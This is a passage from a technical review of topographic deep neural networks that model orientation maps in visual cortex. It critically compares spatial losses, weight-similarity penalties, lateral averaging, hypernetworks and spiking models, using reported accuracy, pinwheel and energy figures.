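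The spatial loss changed the tuning of single units as well as their layout, unlike sorting filters after training, which changes only the layout. The main peak of the average tuning curve was 61.5° wide at α = 0, narrowed to 49.7° under a weak spatial loss and widened to 68.2° at α = 0.5. Units at α = 0.5 responded weakly to motion opposite to their preferred direction, at about 0.3 of the peak. About 72% of these units were clearly selective for direction, compared with roughly 80% of cells in macaque MT.

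Gu and colleagues counted 24 pinwheels in less than a tenth of their model's sheet, or 6 per mm², and compare this with about 4.9 per mm² in monkeys. They calculated the monkey density rather than counting pinwheels. They used π/Λ², a rule derived from orientation maps in V1, with a column spacing (Λ) of 0.8 mm measured in MT of owl monkeys. If pinwheels were scattered independently, a count of 24 would have a standard error of about 5, so the difference between the two densities is within one standard error.

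A larger difficulty is that the designers chose the scale in millimetres. They gave layer 7 an area of 50 mm² to match MT. The same layout on a sheet of 100 mm² would have 3 pinwheels per mm². Layer 7 has 196 image positions, so each complete set of 256 filters starts out in about 0.26 mm², which already favours a fine-grained map. The agreement also depends partly on the choice of α, since Gu and colleagues call 0.5 optimal without giving a criterion independent of the match to macaque data.

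The way they drew the maps makes the pinwheel counts less certain. They divided the sheet into 490,000 bins, nearly ten for every unit, and smoothed the result before looking for pinwheels. Smoothing can create pinwheels even from noise. The difference in count between values of α is more reliable than the count at any one value, because they processed all the maps the same way.

### A spiking version

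Each unit in the TDANN outputs a single number for each image. In the networks of Zhou and colleagues, each unit either fires or stays silent at each of a few time steps, so the spatial loss can take account of when units fire as well as how much. Their main network, a spiking ResNet-18, uses four time steps.

Their objective has two spatial terms. The first is the TDANN's loss, computed on average firing rates. The second replaces the correlation of rates in that loss with a measure of synchrony, which counts how often two units fire within a short time of each other and divides by the same count for each unit compared with itself. If one unit fires at steps 1 and 2 and another at steps 3 and 4, their rates are equal, but their synchrony with a window of one step is only 0.29. Two units that fire at exactly the same steps score 1.

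The timing term had little effect on the orientation map, whose smoothness was 0.767 with both terms at a weight of 50 and 0.755 without the timing term. Nearly all the map's order came from the part of the loss that the spiking network shares with the TDANN.

More notably, Zhou and colleagues report that topography caused no drop in ImageNet accuracy, whereas earlier topographic networks lost between 3% and 16.57%. Their network classified 58.34% of images correctly with both weights at 50, and 58.72% with the rate term at 10 and the timing term at 90. With both at 10, it scored about 58.5%, similar to the spiking network without spatial terms. These differences are too small to read as gains or losses, because the standard error of a score near 58% on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images is 0.22 percentage points, before any variation between training runs.

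The topographic spiking network showed no drop in accuracy relative to a spiking network that is much less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-18. Its absolute accuracy is about the same as that of the gradient-based network of Dehghani and colleagues, which lost accuracy but started from a higher level. The map may not reduce accuracy in a spiking network, or spiking units may already limit the network so much that the extra constraint hardly matters. On CIFAR-100 the score rose slightly, from 73.01% to 73.97%.

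Dehghani and colleagues had reported a decline of 26% for the TDANN, but the map may not account for all of it. The published TDANNs learned without labels, and such networks usually classify ImageNet less accurately than supervised ones of the same size. A fair estimate of the map's effect on accuracy would compare each topographic network with one that has the same task and the same kind of units but no spatial loss, as Zhou and colleagues did.

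They also tested how well the networks predict recorded V1 responses, using a public set of benchmarks called Brain-Score. The spiking network scored 0.682 without the spatial terms and 0.685 with them. Among ordinary networks, a ResNet-18 scored 0.691 and the TDANN scored 0.693. Adding an orientation map made almost no difference to the prediction of V1 responses. This is expected because the test does not use the cells' positions.

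## Maps from similar weights in neighbouring units

The spatial loss of a TDANN compares units' responses and keeps weight sharing. A more direct way to make neighbouring units on a sheet similar is to give each unit its own weights, as in a locally connected layer, and penalise differences between neighbours' weights.

*Introducing Local Weight Autocorrelation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a thesis from Radboud University, describes an early version called the Hypercolumn layer, a locally connected layer that penalises the distance between the weight vectors of nearby units. In networks trained to classify images, these layers produced smooth orientation maps near the input and regions selective for object categories deeper in the network. The penalty reduced overfitting, the tendency to do well on the training images and worse on new ones, but did not substantially improve accuracy.

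### The All-Topographic Neural Network

Lu and colleagues built a whole network on this principle, the All-Topographic Neural Network (All-TNN). It has six locally connected layers followed by a final layer that names the object. Each of the six starts out with the same shape as a convolutional layer, a grid of image positions with a list of channels at each. Lu and colleagues unfold the channels at each position into a square, so the sheet measures

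(height × √channels) by (width × √channels)

An All-TNN has a square block of units for each image position. The units in a block receive input from the same image patch, and neighbouring blocks receive input from neighbouring patches. Each unit learns its own weights, whereas a convolutional layer would repeat the same set of weights in every block.

The spatial loss compares each unit's weights, wᵢⱼ, with those of the next unit down and the next unit to the right:

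L_S = Σ_layers (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ½ [d(wᵢⱼ, wᵢ₊₁,ⱼ) + d(wᵢⱼ, wᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)]

N is the number of units in the layer, and d is the cosine distance:

d(w, w′) = 1 − (w · w′) / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖)

Training minimises the classification loss plus α times L_S. The sheet wraps around, so a unit on the right edge has a neighbour on the left edge and every unit has the same number of neighbours. Comparing each unit with all eight of its neighbours gave a similar but smoother map. The permutation argument about locally connected layers no longer applies, because exchanging two units usually changes L_S.

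The cosine distance ignores the overall strength of a filter but depends on every detail of its pattern. For a grating-like filter with several stripes, the approximate distances are:

| Neighbouring filter | Cosine distance |
|---|---|
| The same pattern, twice as strong | 0 |
| Same orientation, phase shifted by 45° | 0.29 |
| Same orientation, phase shifted by 90° | 1 |
| Perpendicular orientation | 1 |
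| Same orientation, bright and dark stripes exchanged | 2 |

Shifting a filter's phase by a quarter of a cycle therefore increases the loss as much as rotating the filter by 90 degrees. The loss pushes neighbouring units towards the same phase as well as the same orientation, whereas neighbouring cells in V1 have disordered phases. The published orientation maps cannot show this difference, because Lu and colleagues tested each unit with gratings at several phases and kept only the largest response.

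The same property restricts the filters around a pinwheel, where preferred orientation turns through 180° over a full circuit. A filter with a bright central stripe looks the same after a half-turn, so its weights can change smoothly all the way round. An edge filter ends up with its bright and dark sides swapped, at a distance of 2 from where it started, unless its phase also shifts by half a cycle along the way. If the weights change smoothly around a pinwheel, its filters should either be symmetrical or change phase steadily around the centre. Plotting the phases of the units around an All-TNN's pinwheels would test this.

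Lu and colleagues chose to compare weights because units with similar weights detect similar features and so also have correlated responses. Units with different weights could also have correlated responses if they detect different features that often occur in the same pictures. But a penalty on weights is hard to translate into biology, since each neuron would have to match the strengths of its connections to those of its neighbours. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their loss may not capture the brain's mechanism, and they suggest limits on wiring or energy as more plausible replacements.

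### The first-layer map and its controls

Lu and colleagues trained their networks on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories chosen for their importance to people. They compared the All-TNN with an ordinary convolutional network and with a locally connected network that was identical to the All-TNN except that α was 0. Both controls had the same number of layers and units as the All-TNN.

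The locally connected control is the more important of the two because it separates the effect of the spatial loss from the effect of dropping weight sharing. For their 2023 preprint, Lu and colleagues trained ten All-TNNs and ten convolutional networks, but only two locally connected networks because of limited computing resources. For the 2025 journal article, they trained five of each control and five All-TNNs at each of three values of α.

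Orientation tuning was measured from the vector sum of responses to gratings at eight angles. The first layer of the All-TNN had a smooth orientation map with pinwheels. The convolutional network repeated the same pattern of preferences at every position, and the locally connected network had a salt-and-pepper arrangement. All three networks learned from the same photographs, so neither the images nor the overlap between neighbouring patches is enough to produce a smooth map.

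All the gratings had a wavelength of three pixels, close to the finest a pixel grid allows. The maps therefore show orientation preference at a single spatial frequency and may poorly represent units tuned to broad stripes.

The loss was designed to make the weights smooth, so the smoothness of the map is expected. The size of the map's regions also depends on the designer's choice of α, as clusters of similar orientations grew when α rose from 1 to 100. Lu and colleagues say that no single value of α is best overall. The table gives the accuracy on new ecoset images, a smoothness score equal to 1/L_S, and an estimate of energy use relative to the locally connected network.

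| Network | Accuracy | Smoothness of weights | Relative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 43.2% | 0.34 | 10.4 |
| Locally connected | 36.9% | 0.34 | 1 |
| All-TNN, α = 1 | 34.5% | 1.4 | 0.95 |
| All-TNN, α = 10 | 36.0% | 17.2 | 0.64 |
| All-TNN, α = 100 | 35.8% | 364 | 0.37 |

Most of the drop in accuracy comes from removing weight sharing, which lowers accuracy by about six percentage points before any spatial loss is added. This makes sense because a shared filter learns from every position in every image, while a separate unit learns from only one patch per image. Adding the spatial loss lowers accuracy by a further one to two and a half points, and this further drop does not grow steadily with α.

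The spatial loss did not raise accuracy, though it might have been expected to, since it limits how freely the weights can fit the training images. Lu and colleagues suggest the reason is that the loss is symmetric. When a useful filter lies beside a poor one, the loss pulls the useful filter towards the poor one as well as the reverse. The rule that Dehghani and colleagues used in ResNet-18 avoids this by moving only the winner's neighbours.

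The orientation map does not require labels. Lu and colleagues also trained five All-TNNs with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, at α = 10, then froze the weights and fitted a final layer to classify the objects. The orientation maps were much the same as before, and accuracy rose to 41.0%. That gain is hard to interpret because SimCLR requires much stronger alterations of the training images.

### Early order and a diverse centre

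The orientation map was absent before training and appeared within the first few epochs (passes through the training images). Accuracy kept rising long afterwards, but the map's layout barely changed. Lu and colleagues compare this with the visual cortex of infants, where the large-scale organisation matures early and may guide later learning. A simpler explanation is that the spatial loss acts directly on the first layer's weights from the first step, while the classification loss reaches them through five other layers that are still learning. The order in which the two objectives take effect may therefore reveal little about brain development.

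The map is not equally varied everywhere. To measure this, Lu and colleagues moved a window of 8 × 8 units across the sheet, sorted the preferred orientations inside it into eight bins and calculated the Shannon entropy:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of units in bin k. The entropy is 0 if all the units prefer the same orientation and ln 8, or 2.08, if the eight bins are equally full. In the All-TNN, it was highest near the centre of the image and fell towards the edges, more steeply at larger α. In both controls it was nearly constant.

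The wrapped sheet has no built-in centre, so the difference must come from the photographs. Varied filters are most useful where the objects usually are. Elsewhere, training benefits more from lowering the spatial loss. When Lu and colleagues trained an All-TNN on images shifted 30 pixels (a fifth of the image's width) down and to the right, the diverse region moved with the images. The blank strip left by the shift along the top and left sides probably added to the effect, because varied filters would be useless there.

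Lu and colleagues liken the diverse centre to cortical magnification, the larger area of V1 devoted to each degree of the visual field near the centre of gaze. The resemblance is loose, because the All-TNN has the same number of units at every image position and differs at the edges by repeating orientations. According to Hubel's account of hypercolumns, V1 has less tissue per degree for the periphery but keeps the full range of orientations there.

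If the units near the edges are redundant, the network should be able to do without them. In the preprint, Lu and colleagues removed the half of the units in the least varied regions, and accuracy fell to 90.91% of its intact level. Removing the half in the most varied regions reduced it to 57.87%. In the journal article, Lu and colleagues removed only a quarter of the units:

| Network | Intact | Least varied quarter removed | Most varied quarter removed |
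|---|---|---|---|
| All-TNN, α = 1 | 34.5% | 30.5% | 21.1% |
| All-TNN, α = 10 | 35.9% | 29.1% | 10.2% |
| All-TNN, α = 100 | 35.7% | 24.5% | 10.1% |
| Locally connected | 37.0% | 25.7% | 32.1% |

At α = 10, accuracy fell to 81% and 28% of the intact level, so removing fewer units did more damage than in the preprint. The preprint's networks may have tolerated missing units better because they were trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each step. The contrast between the two regions is large in both versions, but the exact percentages depend on how the networks were trained.

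In the locally connected network, by contrast, removing the less varied units does more damage than removing the more varied ones. Low variety is therefore a sign of dispensable units only when the spatial loss caused it.

However, the most varied units also receive input from the part of the image containing the object, so removing them would badly hurt performance even if their variety were unimportant. The network trained on shifted images gave the same result, with performance falling from 25% to 3.5% without the most varied units and to 22.1% without the least varied. Lu and colleagues take this as proof that variety matters, rather than distance from the centre of the sheet. But the shift moved the objects and the varied units together, so the drop could still be due to either the loss of variety or the loss of input from the object. Removing the same central positions from the locally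 connected network would help distinguish the two.

### Energy use and human errors

Since the map does not improve recognition, Lu and colleagues looked for a benefit in energy. They estimated what each network would consume if neurons carried out its calculations:

E = ⅔ E_pre + ⅓ E_post

E_pre is the sum of the sizes of the signals arriving at each unit, a proxy for the energy used in transmission at synapses. E_post is the sum of the units' outputs, a proxy for the energy used in firing. After 35 epochs, the All-TNN with α = 10 used 36% less energy than the locally connected network, and the one with α = 100 used 63% less. The reduction was greatest towards the edges of the image.

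The convolutional network used about ten times as much as the locally connected one, although neither has a smooth map. The spatial loss can explain only the difference between the All-TNNs and the locally connected network.

Even that difference is uncertain, because the energy estimate depends on the size of the weights. Halving a layer's weights and constants would halve its estimated energy, but the network would classify images as before because each layer's normalisation step rescales its activity to a standard range. The cosine distance also ignores the size of the weights. Part of the energy saving could therefore come from smaller weights, and a comparison that first equalised their size would show how much of the saving remains.

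Lu and colleagues also asked whether the networks make errors in the same places as people. Thirty volunteers named objects that appeared for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 positions on a screen. For each object category, Lu and colleagues charted the volunteers' accuracy across the positions and correlated this chart with the same chart for each network. The mean correlation was 0.096 for the convolutional network, 0.235 for the locally connected network and 0.306 for the All-TNN with α = 10. Dropping weight sharing thus accounts for about two thirds of the improvement.

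A second comparison used only the differences between the categories' charts, which removes any general advantage of the centre. The All-TNN with α = 10 scored 0.185, against 0.081 for the locally connected network. The All-TNNs trained with SimCLR had similar orientation maps but scored −0.014, so an orientation map alone does not give a network human-like biases for particular objects.

### Similar weights among shared filters

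A penalty on weights also works with weight sharing if each filter, rather than each unit, has one place on the sheet. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025) used this layout, as Dehghani and colleagues had for their competing filters, and added a loss that compares the sheet with a blurred copy of itself.

The calculation takes one weight at a time, such as the top left weight for the first input channel, and writes down its value in every filter on the sheet. This gives a small image, Cᵢ. The program shrinks the image by a factor of three in each direction and enlarges it again to produce the blurred version, Cᵢ′. The loss is the negative of their average cosine similarity:

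L_topo = −(1/N) Σᵢ (Cᵢ · Cᵢ′) / (‖Cᵢ‖ ‖Cᵢ′‖)

Here N is the number of weights in each filter. Suppose a weight has the values 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 across a row of six filters, and blurring replaces each group of three with its average. Blurring leaves this row unchanged, so the similarity is 1. If the values alternate between 1 and −1, the averages are ⅓ and −⅓, and the similarity is 0.33. Training minimises the classification loss plus τ times L_topo, so a larger τ gives a smoother sheet.

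Deb and colleagues compared the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet with and without the loss. Applying it to 19 convolutional layers reduced accuracy by 7%. When they constrained eight places in the network, as in the TDANN, the reduction was 3%. They reported the TDANN's own reduction as 5% in one passage and 6% in another. At τ = 50, the strongest setting, a TopoNet's accuracy fell by 25%. A mild constraint thus reduces accuracy fairly little, but the reduction depends on how many layers are constrained and how strongly.

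The 19 layers are those in ResNet-18's residual blocks, so they exclude the first layer, which contains the edge filters. Deb and colleagues' maps show selectivity for faces, bodies, scenes, object size and animacy. TopoNets are therefore evidence about how much performance a network loses when its weights are smooth, not about orientation maps.

They also tested the networks on Brain-Score's V1 benchmarks. The TopoNets scored between 0.656 and 0.726. Some scored higher than the ordinary ResNet-18 and some lower, and the scores did not steadily rise or fall as τ increased.

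### Similar weights or similar responses

The TDANN and the All-TNN differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show whether it is better to match responses or weights. Truong and Hasson tested the two kinds of loss in otherwise identical networks in *Beyond topography* (2026). They applied each loss only to the last layer before the output. This layer follows a step that averages each channel over the whole image, so its units have no separate positions in the visual field and the grid is not a model of V1.

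The response loss was 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two neighbours' responses across a batch of images. The weight loss was the Euclidean distance between two neighbours' weight vectors. Truong and Hasson criticise losses that also compare distant units for building in clustering, so both of these losses compared only immediate neighbours.

They trained small networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, with a grid of 11 × 11 units, ten runs per setting and six strengths of each loss. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-34 on 100 ImageNet categories, with a 16 × 16 grid and five runs per setting. Strong constraints lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 2%. The ResNet-34 networks all scored between 88.9% and 89.3%, with or without a spatial loss. Accuracy fell much less than in the All-TNN or TopoNets, but only one late layer had to be smooth.

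Matching weights produced smoother grids than matching responses. In the larger networks, Truong and Hasson measured smoothness with Moran's I, which is near 0 for a random layout and positive when neighbours have similar activity. Moran's I was about 0.2 to 0.3 with the response loss and 0.40 to 0.72 with the weight loss, depending on the strength of the loss. With the weight loss, strongly correlated units also lay close together, as they should in a map.

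With the response loss, nearly all the units in the larger networks were strongly correlated, however far apart they were. This was a shortcut to a low loss. A common factor that raises every unit's response to some images and lowers it for others makes every pair of neighbours highly correlated, while small differences between the units can still carry the information needed to name the object.

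Effective dimensionality, which estimates how many independent ways the responses vary, supports this explanation. It was 53 in the network without a spatial loss and 1.03 with the weaker response loss. The second figure rose to 49 when Truong and Hasson rescaled the responses to each image to the same overall size, which removes the common factor. With the weaker weight loss, effective dimensionality was 38 before rescaling and 37 after, so matching weights did reduce the variety of the responses.

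The shortcut does not carry over directly to the TDANN, whose loss depends only on relative similarity. The All-TNN's cosine loss is more vulnerable, since a large component common to all the filters, such as sensitivity to overall brightness, would bring all the weight vectors close together. But the smooth orientation map shows that the filters did not become alike only in this way, because responses to gratings depend on what remains after overall brightness cancels out.

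A network can also halve the Euclidean distance loss without changing its answers, by halving all the weights into the grid and doubling those from the grid to the output layer. This may affect one of the main findings, that networks with the weight loss were the least disturbed by random noise added to the output weights. Noise of a fixed size matters less when the weights are larger and the signals passing through them are smaller. The finding would be more secure if the noise had been scaled to the weights.

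The choice of Euclidean or cosine distance may also explain a difference in timing. On CIFAR-10, Truong and Hasson's weight-similarity loss began to fall only in the second half of training, while the All-TNN's map appeared in the first few epochs. Euclidean distances, unlike cosine distances, tend to grow as weights grow, even if the patterns are becoming more alike. Truong and Hasson caution that their results may not extend to other ways of matching weights, including the one Lu and colleagues used.

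## Maps without a spatial loss

The TDANN and the All-TNN both depend on a spatial loss. Qian, Dehghani and colleagues (2024), in *Local lateral connectivity is sufficient for replicating cortex-like topographical organization*, argue that such a loss may be unnecessary. Their network is trained only to classify photographs, but it mixes each filter's response with those of its neighbours on a sheet, and its filters form a map. Pooling over neighbouring filters had already produced maps in sparse coding models, such as that of Boutin and colleagues, but those models were trained to reconstruct images.

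Two other recent models form maps without a spatial loss. One calculates each unit's weights from its position, and the other simulates spiking neurons that excite and inhibit their neighbours. In every case the designer still decides which units are close together, so the claim that maps form without an explicit spatial constraint depends on whether that decision counts as one.

### Averaging the responses of neighbours

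Qian and colleagues started from ResNet-18 and arranged each layer's channels in a two-dimensional grid. A fixed operation replaces each response with an average of the responses around it on the grid, at the same image position. They tried a plain average, a Gaussian average that gives closer channels more weight, and a "Mexican hat", which adds nearby responses and subtracts those slightly farther away. They call these lateral connections, after the connections between neighbouring cells in V1.

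The averaging range shrinks during training, as the neighbourhood does in Kohonen's algorithm. Qian and colleagues also joined the sheets of successive layers by placing the previous layer's responses along the edge of the current sheet before averaging. They trained the whole network on ImageNet with an ordinary classification loss.

The averaging operation comes from Bashivan, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Kernel Ensembles with Kernel Average Pooling*, who wanted to make networks harder to fool with adversarial images. They also explain why it makes neighbouring filters similar. Take a row of filters whose responses wᵢ · x feed a single output y through outgoing weights vᵢ, without rectification. In an ordinary network, the gradient for filter i depends only on its own outgoing weight:

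∂y/∂wᵢ = vᵢ x

If the network first averages each response with the responses on either side, the gradient becomes

∂y/∂wᵢ = ⅓ (vᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ + vᵢ₊₁) x

Suppose four adjacent filters, A, B, C and D, have outgoing weights of 2, 3, −3 and 1. The gradients for the middle two are:

| Network | Gradient for B | Gradient for C |
|---|---|---|
| Without averaging | 3x | −3x |
| With averaging | (2 + 3 − 3)x/3 = 0.67x | (3 − 3 + 1)x/3 = 0.33x |

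Training pushes B and C in opposite directions without averaging but in the same direction with it, because their sums share two of their three terms. When the average covers K filters, immediate neighbours share K − 1 terms and filters K or more places apart share none. The gradients therefore become less similar with distance along the row.

Bashivan and colleagues argue that neighbouring filters remain different because each one contributes to several overlapping averages. If the averages do not overlap, the filters form separate groups, as they do with separate pooling blocks.

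### Smoothness from the averaging itself

Bashivan and colleagues apply the averaging directly after the convolution, before rectification. Averaging the responses at that point gives the same result as averaging the filters, so the layer behaves like an ordinary convolutional layer with blurred filters.

Blurred filters resemble their neighbours even if the original filters are random. With a plain average over 3 × 3 filters, two horizontal neighbours average six of the same nine filters, so their weights have an expected correlation of about 0.67 before any training. If Qian and colleagues' layers have the same order of operations, part of the smoothness in their maps could come from this blur. The blur contributes less as the averaging range shrinks. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one that has the same final range would show how much training added to the smoothness.

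Averaging can also turn weight decay into something close to a spatial loss. Suppose one weight must alternate between 1 and −1 along a row of filters after averaging. Averaging over three neighbours reduces this pattern to a third of its size, so the original weights must alternate between 3 and −3. Weight decay penalises the square of each weight, so the penalty is nine times that for a row of identical filters. For a smooth wave that repeats every eight filters, averaging raises the penalty to only about 1.5 times what it would otherwise be.

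In an ordinary network, weight decay does not depend on position, but with averaging it favours smooth layouts. The normalisation step that follows may weaken this effect, because it makes the overall size of a channel's weights irrelevant. Bashivan and colleagues found that their ImageNet networks performed better with weaker weight decay. One possible reason is that, with averaging, weight decay penalises varied filters more than similar ones.

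### V1-like results and accuracy

Qian and colleagues tested their network with gratings. Preferences for orientation, spatial frequency and colour changed smoothly across the sheet, and the similarity between units fell exponentially with distance. About 60% of the orientation differences within the laterally connected area were below 45°, close to a published measurement from the cortex. Random orientations would give 50%, so this match is weak evidence of an orderly map.

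Orientation and spatial frequency tended to change fastest in directions at right angles to each other, as they do in macaque V1. This result is more informative because averaging makes neighbours similar in both properties but does not directly specify the angle between their gradients.

The map came with a large drop in accuracy on ImageNet:

| Network | Accuracy | Drop in percentage points | Relative drop |
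|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 69.57% | – | – |
| Lateral connections (Gaussian) | 53% | 16.6 | 24% |
| TDANN | 43.9% | 25.7 | 37% |

Dehghani and colleagues, from the same group, later reported a 26% decline for the TDANN, which matches the drop in percentage points here. If their other declines are also in percentage points, their gradient-based competition lost 11 points, so it preserved accuracy better than lateral averaging did.

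The published TDANNs learned without labels, so the lead over the TDANN does not show that lateral connections harm recognition less than a spatial loss does.

Bashivan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with noise added to its inputs and responses. Accuracy was 48.4% without averaging and 12.1% with averaging over a fixed range. With four times as many filters per layer, the averaged network reached 37.4%. Bashivan and colleagues suspect that the smaller network could not hold enough distinct groups of similar filters for 1,000 classes. Shrinking the range, as Qian and colleagues did, should allow more varied filters, although their network also differed in other ways.

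Lateral connections produce a map only if they are local. *Incorporating Visual Cortical Lateral Connection Properties into CNN* (2025) describes a convolutional network that learns lateral connections between channels. Channels with similar filters developed similar outgoing lateral weights, much as lateral connections in the cortex tend to join regions with similar preferred orientations. But if the channels have no positions on a sheet, their order remains arbitrary, and the similarity exists only in the pattern of connections.

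### Weights generated from position

In *Deep Neural Networks with Biologically Inspired Local Connectivity and Topographic Organization*, a master's thesis from Charles University, Rechtorík (2026) asks whether a network's architecture can produce a map without a similarity loss. The thesis introduces LocalLinear, a locally connected layer that can join two sheets of units with different sizes and densities.

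LocalLinear does not learn its weights one by one. A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates each weight from a description of the unit and the offset between the unit and its input. If the description is the unit's position, s, the weight for an input at offset u is

w = f(s, u)

where f is the function that the hypernetwork learns. Neighbouring units get similar weights as long as f changes gradually with s. They also learn together, because an adjustment to f that improves one unit's weights usually changes its neighbours' weights in a similar way. Exchanging two distant units would require sudden jumps in f, so the permutation argument no longer applies.

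The clearest smooth orientation maps came from sinusoidal generators, which build f from sine functions. A likely reason is that oriented filters and orientation maps both consist of repeating patterns, which sines produce easily. For example, a generator could give the unit at position s along a row the weights

w(u, v) = cos[(2π/λ)(u cos θ + v sin θ)], θ = 180° × s/Λ

where u and v are now the horizontal and vertical offsets. The outer cosine draws stripes across the unit's patch of the image. The inner sine and cosine turn the stripes as s increases. If the column spacing Λ is 16 units, the preferred orientation turns by 11.25° from one unit to the next and repeats after 16 units. A generator made of rectified units would have to build the same patterns from many straight segments. This simple formula gives a regular sequence along a row. For pinwheels, the orientation would have to depend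 on both coordinates of the sheet.

A sinusoidal generator can give neighbouring units similar weights before training, since random sine functions are also smooth. As with averaging, an untrained network would be a useful control. The range of frequencies available to the generator may also affect the column spacing.

The most accurate hypernetwork variant classified images about as well as convolutional networks that used the same number of arithmetic operations. Rechtorík names this variant separately from the sinusoidal generators, so the comparison does not show that a single network can produce the clearest map and also match the accuracy of convolutional networks.

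The result is still encouraging for networks without weight sharing. Lu and colleagues lost accuracy by giving every unit separate weights. A hypernetwork may avoid some of that loss because all the units learn through the same generator. However, the two studies matched their networks in different ways.

### A self-evolving spiking network

*Visual Pinwheel Centers Act as Geometric Saliency Detectors* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) takes an approach closer to von der Malsburg's. Its self-evolving spiking neural network learns without labels or a classification task, and each connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. *Emergent Orientation Maps* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) examines how the maps form in the same model.

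Spiking alone does not explain the result. Zhou and colleagues used spiking networks trained only on classification as their baseline without topography. The self-evolving network also has local connections within its sheet, which holds 4,900 excitatory and 1,225 inhibitory neurons and wraps around at the edges. The initial strength of a connection falls with distance d:

W₀ = α exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The width σ is 3.5 grid steps for connections between excitatory neurons, 2.1 for those between inhibitory neurons, and 2.6 or 2.9 for those between the two types, depending on the direction. These widths are based on the lengths of axons and dendrites in V1. The program removes connections weaker than 0.01, so excitatory neurons connect directly only to others within about ten steps.

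Inhibition can spread slightly farther than excitation, even though direct inhibitory connections are short. An excitatory neuron activates nearby inhibitory neurons, which suppress other excitatory neurons. The combined width of these two steps is √(2.6² + 2.9²) = 3.9, compared with 3.5 for direct excitation.

This arrangement avoids the assumption that direct inhibitory connections reach farther than excitatory ones. *Developing orientation maps using realistic patterns of lateral connectivity* (Rudiger, Law and colleagues, 2013) criticises older models for almost always including such connections. Anatomical tracing shows instead that neurons with long-range connections are excitatory. Rudiger and colleagues describe a consensus that long-range inhibition works indirectly, through local inhibitory neurons. The spiking network also inhibits indirectly, but over short distances.

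Each excitatory neuron also receives input from a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, and neighbouring neurons have overlapping patches. The network views pieces of natural photographs for 100 milliseconds each and then updates its connections. Connections from the image to excitatory neurons, and between excitatory neurons, follow the rule

ΔW ∝ yx − y²W

where x is the activity of the sender and y that of the receiver. The first term strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, and the second prevents unlimited growth. Connections to or from inhibitory neurons follow a different rule:

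ΔW ∝ yx − ⟨y⟩⟨x⟩(1 + W)

This rule settles at W = ⟨yx⟩/(⟨y⟩⟨x⟩) − 1, where the angle brackets mean long-run averages. If two neurons each have an average activity of 2 and fire independently, ⟨yx⟩ is 4 and the connection settles at 0. If they fire together often enough to raise ⟨yx⟩ to 8, the connection settles at 1.

Neither rule refers to a neuron's position or preferred orientation. According to Wang and colleagues, the map forms because neighbouring neurons with overlapping patches receive similar input and tend to fire together. This strengthens the excitatory connections between them, so their preferred orientations converge. Inhibition also grows between correlated neurons, which stops the whole sheet from adopting one orientation.

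Patches of neurons with similar orientation preferences form first, and pinwheels develop where the patches meet. Within a patch, training strengthened each neuron's connections mainly to neurons with similar preferences. At a pinwheel centre, the connections remained evenly spread across orientations. When Wang and colleagues trained a settled network on new photographs, some neurons changed their tuning slightly, but the pinwheel centres hardly moved.

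### Pinwheels or a salt-and-pepper arrangement

The same network can produce either arrangement, depending on how much neighbouring patches overlap. Pinwheels appeared when the overlap reached about 10 of the 16 pixels:

| Overlap between neighbours | Greatest separation with shared pixels | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 2 grid steps | Salt-and-pepper |
| 12 pixels | 3 grid steps | Many pinwheels, small column spacing |
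| 15 pixels | 15 grid steps | Fewer pinwheels, larger column spacing |

The size of the patches explains the middle column. With an overlap of 9 pixels, each patch is 7 pixels from the next, so patches three steps apart share no pixels. Many of the neurons that excite one another then receive unrelated input, and their connections are less likely to strengthen. Widening the lateral connections also increased the column spacing and reduced the number of pinwheels.

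Zhong and colleagues use overlap to explain why mice have a salt-and-pepper arrangement while cats and macaques have pinwheels. They estimate the overlap between neighbouring neurons at 97.23% in mice, 99.90% in cats and 99.98% in macaques. The order fits the theory, but the values do not fit the model directly, because its threshold for pinwheels is 10 pixels, an overlap of only 62.5%. By that threshold, mice should have pinwheels too.

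Both papers fit a straight line relating the model's percentages to the anatomical ones, with an R² of 0.97. But the line has two free parameters and is fitted to only three species. Real neurons are also packed much more densely than the model's, so the overlap between immediate neighbours is a poor basis for comparison. Comparing how far shared input extends with how far lateral connections reach might be a better test.

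### What counts as a constraint

Qian and colleagues suggest that local lateral connections "alone may be sufficient" to form topographic organisation across the cortex. As they say, their objective contains no reward for similar neighbours. Their explanation is also more biologically plausible, because V1 has lateral connections, whereas a spatial loss requires an unknown process to compare the tuning of neighbouring cells.

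These models still have a spatial constraint, even without a spatial loss. With lateral averaging, the channels are not interchangeable, because moving a filter changes which neighbours it affects. In the other two models, position matters through the function that generates the weights or the connections between neurons. Without some such constraint, distance on the sheet would not affect learning.

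Averaging also resembles an explicit learning rule, because each training step spreads one blurred filter's update to its neighbours, much as Kohonen's neighbourhood function does. Dehghani and colleagues list lateral connections separately from spatial losses, but they describe Kohonen's function as an approximate model of the interaction between nearby cortical neurons. On that description, the averaging layer and the neighbourhood rule simplify the same interaction in different ways.

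The models differ more in how much the designer's choices determine the map in advance. Lateral averaging and a smooth weight generator each make even random filters resemble their neighbours. The spiking network can develop a salt-and-pepper arrangement if the patches overlap too little, even with its lateral wiring and learning rules unchanged. It therefore gives the best support for the idea that local wiring can produce a map without directly requiring similarity. But its map also depends on patches that follow the layout of the sheet, which is another way of building distance into the model. Rewiring each neuron to random partners, while keeping the same connection strengths, would help separate the effect of local connections from that of overlapping input.

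Lower wiring costs do not settle the dispute. Qian and colleagues report that their network reduced wiring as a by-product of learning to recognise objects, and Wang and colleagues report a similar reduction as their map develops. But Wang and colleagues define wiring cost as the sum of 1/W over all connections, where W is connection strength. This measure does not include distance, so stronger connections lower it whether or not similar neurons are close together.

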